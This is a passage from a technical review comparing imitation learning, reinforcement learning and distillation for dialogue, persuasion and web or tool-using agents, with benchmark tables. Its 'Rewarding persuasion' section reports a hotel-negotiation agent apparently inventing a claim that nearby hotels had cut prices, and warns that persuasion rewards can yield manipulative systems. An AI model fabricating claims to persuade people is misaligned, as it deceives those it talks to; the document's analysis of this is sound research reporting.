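The same DeepSeek model played the user and judged the conversations, in both training and testing. Five people also compared the trained agent's conversations with those of GPT-5.5 systems. They preferred the trained agent in 13 of 27 comparisons and GPT-5.5 in three, with no clear preference in the rest. They didn't compare the trained agent with the imitator it started from, so there is no evidence from human judges that the reinforcement learning helped.

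### Negotiating with hotels

In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that phones hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. Their method, REPO, combines three sources of reward. The main one is a reward model trained on people's preferences between replies. A language model also scores replies against written criteria, such as responding to the manager's feelings. Simple rules catch clear errors, such as mentioning an internal term.

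If R is the preference score and E is the sum of the other two scores, limited to between −100 and 100, the total reward is

R + |R| · E/100.

A preference score of 2 becomes 3 when E is 50 and 1 when E is −50. The other scores can therefore change the preference score by up to its own size, but they can't make a bad reply score as a good one.

Zeng and colleagues tested the methods on 30 real conversations and on 45 more in which an earlier model had made mistakes. Three experts agreed on the ratings. On the real conversations, the untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 3.43 out of 5, DPO 3.80, GRPO 4.30 and REPO 4.63. PPO made the model worse. On the 45 difficult conversations, the results in per cent were:

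| Training | Mistake fixed | Fixed with no remaining problem | Fixed with a major problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.3 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| DPO | 93.3 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| PPO | 86.7 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 44.4 | 13.3 |
| REPO | 93.3 | 75.6 | 4.4 |

Imitation fixed as many mistakes as REPO and more than GRPO, but it often introduced a serious new problem. All three reinforcement learning methods used the same settings and training budget, and Zeng and colleagues attribute REPO's lead to its rewards. This evidence suggests that having a reward that fits the task well matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

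REPO is also the only one of these methods tested on real people at a large scale. In 9,653 live conversations, hotels agreed to 25.3% of its requests, compared with 19.3% for the platform's existing system, and 58.9% of hotels answered after its first sentence, compared with 46.7%. Zeng and colleagues describe the success rate as comparable to that of human staff. The existing system, however, was an older design that recognised the hotel manager's intent. The imitation, PPO and GRPO models didn't meet the requirements for a live test, so the result shows that the trained agent works outside a simulation, but not how much of its success comes from reinforcement learning.

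### Overfitting to a simulated listener

A policy that practises with one simulated user may learn that user's weaknesses. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained two small models to change a listener's mind about controversial claims. Qwen2.5-7B was the listener throughout training, and the reward was the change in its stated agreement. The imitation baseline copied conversations in which the untrained model had succeeded. The table gives the average change in agreement over three sets of topics, in percentage points:

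| Persuader and training | Qwen2.5 (training listener) | Llama 3.1 (new) | Phi-4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3B, filtered imitation | 10.1 | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 3B, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3B, filtered imitation | 10.5 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |

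Reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader much better with the training listener, but with Phi-4 as the listener it did worse than the untrained model. The Llama persuader had the same training and improved with all three listeners. A gain with one simulated user may therefore carry over to others or reverse, and testing with Llama 3.1 alone would not have revealed Qwen's decline with Phi-4.

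The Qwen persuader also repeated itself more as training went on. In longer conversations, it stopped making progress after the first few turns. Han and colleagues reduced both problems by giving the persuader predictions of the listener's objections and how strongly the listener held them. With these predictions, its score with Phi-4 recovered to 22.0, about the same as before training.

Han and colleagues also asked people to read 100 of the conversations and judge the listener's final opinion. These judgments agreed with the listener's own report 78% of the time, so the reports mostly match what the listener said in the conversation. But the listener was a language model, and the same arguments might not persuade a person.

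### Rewarding persuasion

An agent can also exploit real people, because a reward for a sale or a change of opinion is the same whether or not the agent was honest. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that these methods could produce systems that manipulate users, or keep them addictively engaged, on a large scale.

The hotel agent may be an example. Zeng and colleagues present one of its replies as better than the human-written answer. In that reply, the agent tells the manager of an e-sports hotel that several similar hotels nearby have already lowered their prices. According to the published instructions, the agent knows only the current and target prices and must not invent information. If those prices were all it knew, it had no basis for the claim.

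Imitation wouldn't necessarily avoid this. The people who prepared the agent's training data also preferred a reply about nearby hotels lowering their prices, and a model that copies such replies learns the same tactic. Reinforcement learning can then make the tactic more common if it works.

Rewards can also favour honesty. In one of Feng and colleagues' scenes, SAVOIR's reward model gave a high rating to a furniture seller's reply admitting that a drawer handle had come off and pointing out that the buyer would get the handle too. Zeng and colleagues add a rule or revise the judge's criteria whenever they notice a new fault, such as an agent negotiating for only one of several rooms. This can correct the faults they notice, but a false claim about other hotels looks like good salesmanship unless someone checks it.

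Han and colleagues recommend telling people when an AI is trying to persuade them and letting them opt out. They also oppose experiments that hide the AI's identity, because the resulting changes of opinion may be impossible to undo.

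## Agents that use tools and websites

When an agent works on a website or calls software tools, the software responds to each action, so the agent can practise without a simulated customer. A program can often check the result too, for example by looking for a confirmation message. But these tasks take many turns, and each action changes what the agent sees next.

### Two ways to fail at a web task

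An agent may have to change the phone number in a user's profile. A demonstration of this task consists of five actions: open the account menu, choose the profile, click on the phone field, type the number and save. Imitation works as long as the agent sees the same pages as in the demonstration. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the agent has just logged out as part of an earlier task and can no longer open the profile page. If nobody logged out in the demonstrations, the agent has never seen how to log back in, and it may try to edit a page it can't reach.

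An agent that learns from rewards could discover that it has to log in first, because only attempts that do so succeed. But an untrained model rarely succeeds, because it tends to write incomplete commands, such as a type command without the text. If it gets each of the five actions right 30% of the time, about one attempt in 400 succeeds. About 98% of GRPO groups of eight attempts then contain no success, so they produce no update.

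### Imitation followed by rewards

Wei and colleagues combined the two methods on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark built on working copies of five kinds of website, including a forum, a shop and a map. Their agent first imitated 9,460 demonstrations. It then practised on 647 tasks with a version of GRPO and an outcome reward. Since a single page can take up thousands of tokens, they replaced earlier pages with short placeholders. The table gives success rates in per cent on 165 other tasks:

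| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Imitation | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Filtered imitation | not reported | 23.0 |
| Imitation weighted by estimated advantage | not reported | 28.5 |
| DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | not reported | 30.3 |
| WebRL, another earlier method | not reported | 42.4 |
| Imitation, then WebAgent-R1's reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 44.8 |

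After imitation, reinforcement learning more than doubled the larger model's success rate. Filtered imitation gained only 2.4 points over plain imitation, so copying successes doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But reinforcement learning without prior imitation didn't help the smaller model, whose success rate fell slightly from 6.1%.

These results come from one small benchmark, on which WebAgent-R1 led WebRL by only four tasks. The gains were also uneven, as the smaller model's success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on a site for managing code but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum.

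### Tool calls and code

In WebAgent-R1, reinforcement learning came on top of imitation. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a model for business software, compares the two as alternatives from the same starting model:

| Test | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls over several turns (BFCL) | 54.12 | 53.25 | 59.50 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 68.64 | 70.04 | 69.41 |
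| Business tasks, mostly single-turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Reinforcement learning had a clear lead only on the multi-turn tool calls. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so it could make competent attempts from the beginning. The result might differ for a less prepared model.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) found a more consistent advantage for reinforcement learning. It trained four models with SFT and with reinforcement learning on the same data, then tested them on three tool-use benchmarks. Reinforcement learning produced the higher score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On τ²-bench, three of the four models scored lower after SFT than before training, with the largest drop, 14.3 points, for Qwen3-8B. The SFT models learned from synthetic attempts, while the reinforcement learning models practised with live tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show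 how well RFT on each model's own successes would have done.

For very small models, a good teacher can matter more than either method. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, trained Qwen3 models to use tools while solving problems in mathematics, science and coding. They had about 3,000 demonstrations for SFT and 30,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The teacher for on-policy distillation was a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned with GRPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

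| Training | 0.6 billion, coding | 0.6 billion, all four tests | 1.7 billion, coding | 1.7 billion, all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 17.1 |
| SFT | 9.6 | 9.0 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| GRPO | 16.0 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 22.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 27.7 | 24.2 | 40.6 | 43.0 |

SFT and GRPO were almost level on the larger student, and distillation beat both by more than 10 points.

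Tools also make distillation harder. In ordinary reasoning the teacher's guidance fades gradually, but a wrong tool call puts a misleading result into the text and can make the guidance unreliable much faster. SOD measures the gap d between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities at each step, and weights the teacher's guidance at step k by roughly

w = d₁ / dₖ, up to a fixed maximum.

If the gap is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 after a failed tool call, the guidance after the failure gets a quarter of its normal weight. The weight rises again if the student recovers. SOD also adds GRPO's outcome reward, which may explain part of its lead over plain distillation.

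### RAGEN's training collapse

Reinforcement learning over many turns can improve a model and then make it much worse. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a choice between two slot machines, the Sokoban puzzle, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and WebShop. Most of the models had only 0.5 billion parameters. With standard PPO and GRPO, performance on the slot machines and Sokoban rose at first and later collapsed. Both methods succeeded on WebShop, where the model already did fairly well before reinforcement learning.

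Wang and colleagues call this failure the "Echo Trap". The slot machines are named Dragon and Phoenix, and the model has to predict from the names which machine pays more on average. Before training, it compared various associations of the two names. After 150 steps, it kept repeating almost the same sentence about picking Dragon and gave no reason.

The reward reinforces whatever wording came before a success, so one template can replace all others. GRPO's scaling may add to the problem, because as rollouts and their rewards become more alike, it magnifies the small differences that remain. In Sokoban, each action reduces the reward by 0.1. If half the rollouts in a failed group take eight actions and half take nine, with otherwise equal rewards, their advantages are +1 and −1. A group split evenly between success and failure would get the same values. GRPO's scaling can't be the only cause,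 because PPO collapsed as well.

A warning sign appears before the collapse. On the frozen lake task with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates came later, and models rarely recovered after them.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. With PPO on the frozen lake task, keeping 75% of the prompts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. It also helped to drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to allow larger increases in probability, and to collect new rollouts after every update instead of every five or ten.

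These changes didn't make the model reason better. In one Sokoban attempt, it planned to "push the target", which is impossible, and still solved the puzzle. Such an attempt earns the full outcome reward. Over 200 training steps, the model's reasoning in Sokoban shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90.

Imitation did much better than reinforcement learning on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues used a search program to produce 1,000 solutions for supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for their stabilised version of reinforcement learning. On Frozen Lake, imitation scored 23% and reinforcement learning 21.8%. Sokoban suits imitation because the program supplies correct solutions and every move has a predictable result, whereas a move on Frozen Lake goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Both are small grid games, and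 few web tasks have a program that can work out the answer.

Other work adds supervision to reinforcement learning to keep training stable. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces collapses in training to control tokens, which mark the structure of a tool call. Reinforcement learning can make these tokens far too probable, which breaks the calls. Alternating between supervised and reinforcement learning updates worked better than applying both at once. In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) let the agent practise without help and use an expert's solution only when computing the update. They also add an imitation loss that fades during training, so the agent is increasingly free to depart from the expert's exact route.

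### How much imitation should come first

A web agent needs enough imitation training to succeed occasionally, but a stronger imitator doesn't always learn more from rewards. In WebAgent-R1, adding long written reasoning to the demonstrations raised the smaller model's success rate after imitation from 20.0% to 24.5%, but after reinforcement learning this version reached only 30.3%, compared with 33.9% without the long reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that fixed patterns of reasoning limited its exploration. The final difference is only six tasks, so it could be due to chance.

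Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the same question in mathematics with hundreds of models. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Two habits made the SFT score misleading:

- Repeating the demonstrations many times. A Mistral model kept improving for four passes during SFT, but its final score stopped improving after two. For a Qwen3 model, SFT raised the immediate score and lowered the final one.
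- Choosing short demonstrations. These were easier to learn and raised the SFT score quickly, but the models then gained less from rewards.

Too little repetition was also a mistake, because two passes over half the examples usually gave better final results than one pass over all of them.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the loss on demonstrations held out from training, which rises when a model starts to memorise, and pass@64. Suppose one model always solves the same 40 of 100 problems, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. Both have 40% accuracy, but the first scores 40% on pass@64 and the second almost 100%. If GRPO samples eight attempts per problem, it gets no updates from the first model, because the attempts in each group all succeed or all fail. About 98% of the second model's groups contain both successes and failures.

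When Kang and colleagues varied the amount of SFT, they ranked the Llama models by each predictor and compared each ranking with the final results. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.75 for the SFT score, 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for pass@64. Unlike held-out loss, pass@64 can be used to compare models that learned from different kinds of demonstrations. A good predictor saves a lot of computation, since each reinforcement learning run took up to five days. Kang and colleagues didn't test agents, and measuring pass@64 for agents would also take a lot of computation because their attempts are long.

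### Learning from the agent's own actions without rewards

Many websites don't give a reliable reward. A form may appear to go through even though a field is wrong. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) shows that an agent can still learn from the results of its own actions. At each state in a demonstration, the agent proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action, and the trainer records the result of each. When booking a flight, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and see an error message.

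They use these records in two ways. In the first, called implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next page s′ from the current page s and its own action a:

loss = −log p(s′ | s, a).

It then imitates the demonstrations as usual. In the second, self-reflection, the model compares the two outcomes and explains why the expert's action was better. If the expert chose a $15 blue shirt and the agent a $30 red one, the explanation might be that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. The model learns to write this explanation followed by the expert's action.

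Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments with all three models. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six of them:

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
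| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On WebShop, a model trained with an eighth of the demonstrations outperformed one that imitated the full set. The WebShop score fell to 25.0% when the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the outcomes.

The method needs demonstrations but no reward. It also needs a safe copy of the environment, because an agent trying out alternatives on a real travel site could buy unwanted tickets. Its gains are small compared with the differences between studies. Wei and colleagues' imitator, using the same Llama model, scored 20.6% on WebArena-Lite, four times the score of the imitator in this study and more than twice that of either new method.

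Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO with identical settings on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. Models that had learned from their own actions ended with better results than those that had learned only by imitation. GRPO without earlier training did worst and was unstable.

### Distillation before rewards

On-policy distillation also uses the agent's own attempts, and two papers from September 2026 use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks that gives partial credit. For 40 steps, the student acted and learned to choose the token that a 32-billion-parameter teacher considered most probable. It then had 60 steps of GRPO without the teacher. The table gives scores on new test tasks after 100 steps in total:

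| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation for all 100 steps | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| GRPO for all 100 steps | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.3 | 61.9 |
| GRPO in two stages of 40 and 60 steps | 76.5 | 59.6 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 96.7 | 68.2 |

Distillation was the weakest method when used alone, but it was the best preparation for reinforcement learning. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the two runs that used only GRPO differed by 10 points on ALFWorld, and distillation followed by GRPO beat the better of them by the same amount. Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a warm-up. The Qwen3 model in the table reached 86.6% on ALFWorld without one, whereas the weaker model in WebAgent-R1 learned nothing without one.

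Qiao and colleagues explain the benefit by how soon the student finds rewards. The student and the teacher act in the same environment, so its probabilities cancel when one compares their attempts. The divergence between their distributions over whole attempts is therefore the sum ε of the divergences at each token. This limits how far apart their success rates can be:

student's success rate ≥ teacher's success rate − √(ε/2).

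If the teacher succeeds 80% of the time and ε is 0.08, the student succeeds at least 60% of the time. For an attempt of 1,000 tokens, that requires an average divergence of 0.00008 per token, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. The experiments also used a simpler loss than the theory. Still, even a modest gain in success rate helps GRPO. If the success rate rises from 2% to 20%, the share of eight-attempt groups containing both successes and failures rises from about 15% to 83%.

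The other paper casts doubt on this as a complete explanation. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three different preparations and then the same reinforcement learning. These are the averages over eight text benchmarks:

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 37.75 | 47.48 |
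| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

SFT gave the highest starting score but the lowest final score. The unprepared and distilled models started with nearly the same accuracy, the same pass@64 (about 80%) and the same share of mixed groups, but finished 7 points apart. Pass@64 would not have predicted this difference, although it predicted final results well for Kang and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moves the student towards the teacher's reasoning while preserving alternatives. At words that often mark a step in reasoning, the distilled model's entropy was 1.05 and the SFT model's was 0.24, so the SFT model gave reinforcement learning much less variety to work with. On 20 benchmarks with images, distillation with a reverse KL loss scored higher than with forward KL before reinforcement learning (60.66 to 60.17) but lower afterwards (63.02 to 64.87). The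 experiments cover reasoning and image questions, so they support Qiao and colleagues' result only indirectly.

Developers have adopted the same order for agents. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model that Meta trained with SFT, then on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark, then reinforcement learning. Meta found that including the distillation stage consistently gave better final results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. It also limited SFT to about one pass over each dataset to keep the model's outputs varied. Rewards had already shaped the earlier stages, since Meta collected successful attempts from Muse Spark's own reinforcement learning runs.

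Distillation is also a fallback when rewards fail. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) turned to it for the SWE-bench agent described earlier. The first stage of Verma's recipe is to check the teacher before distilling from it.
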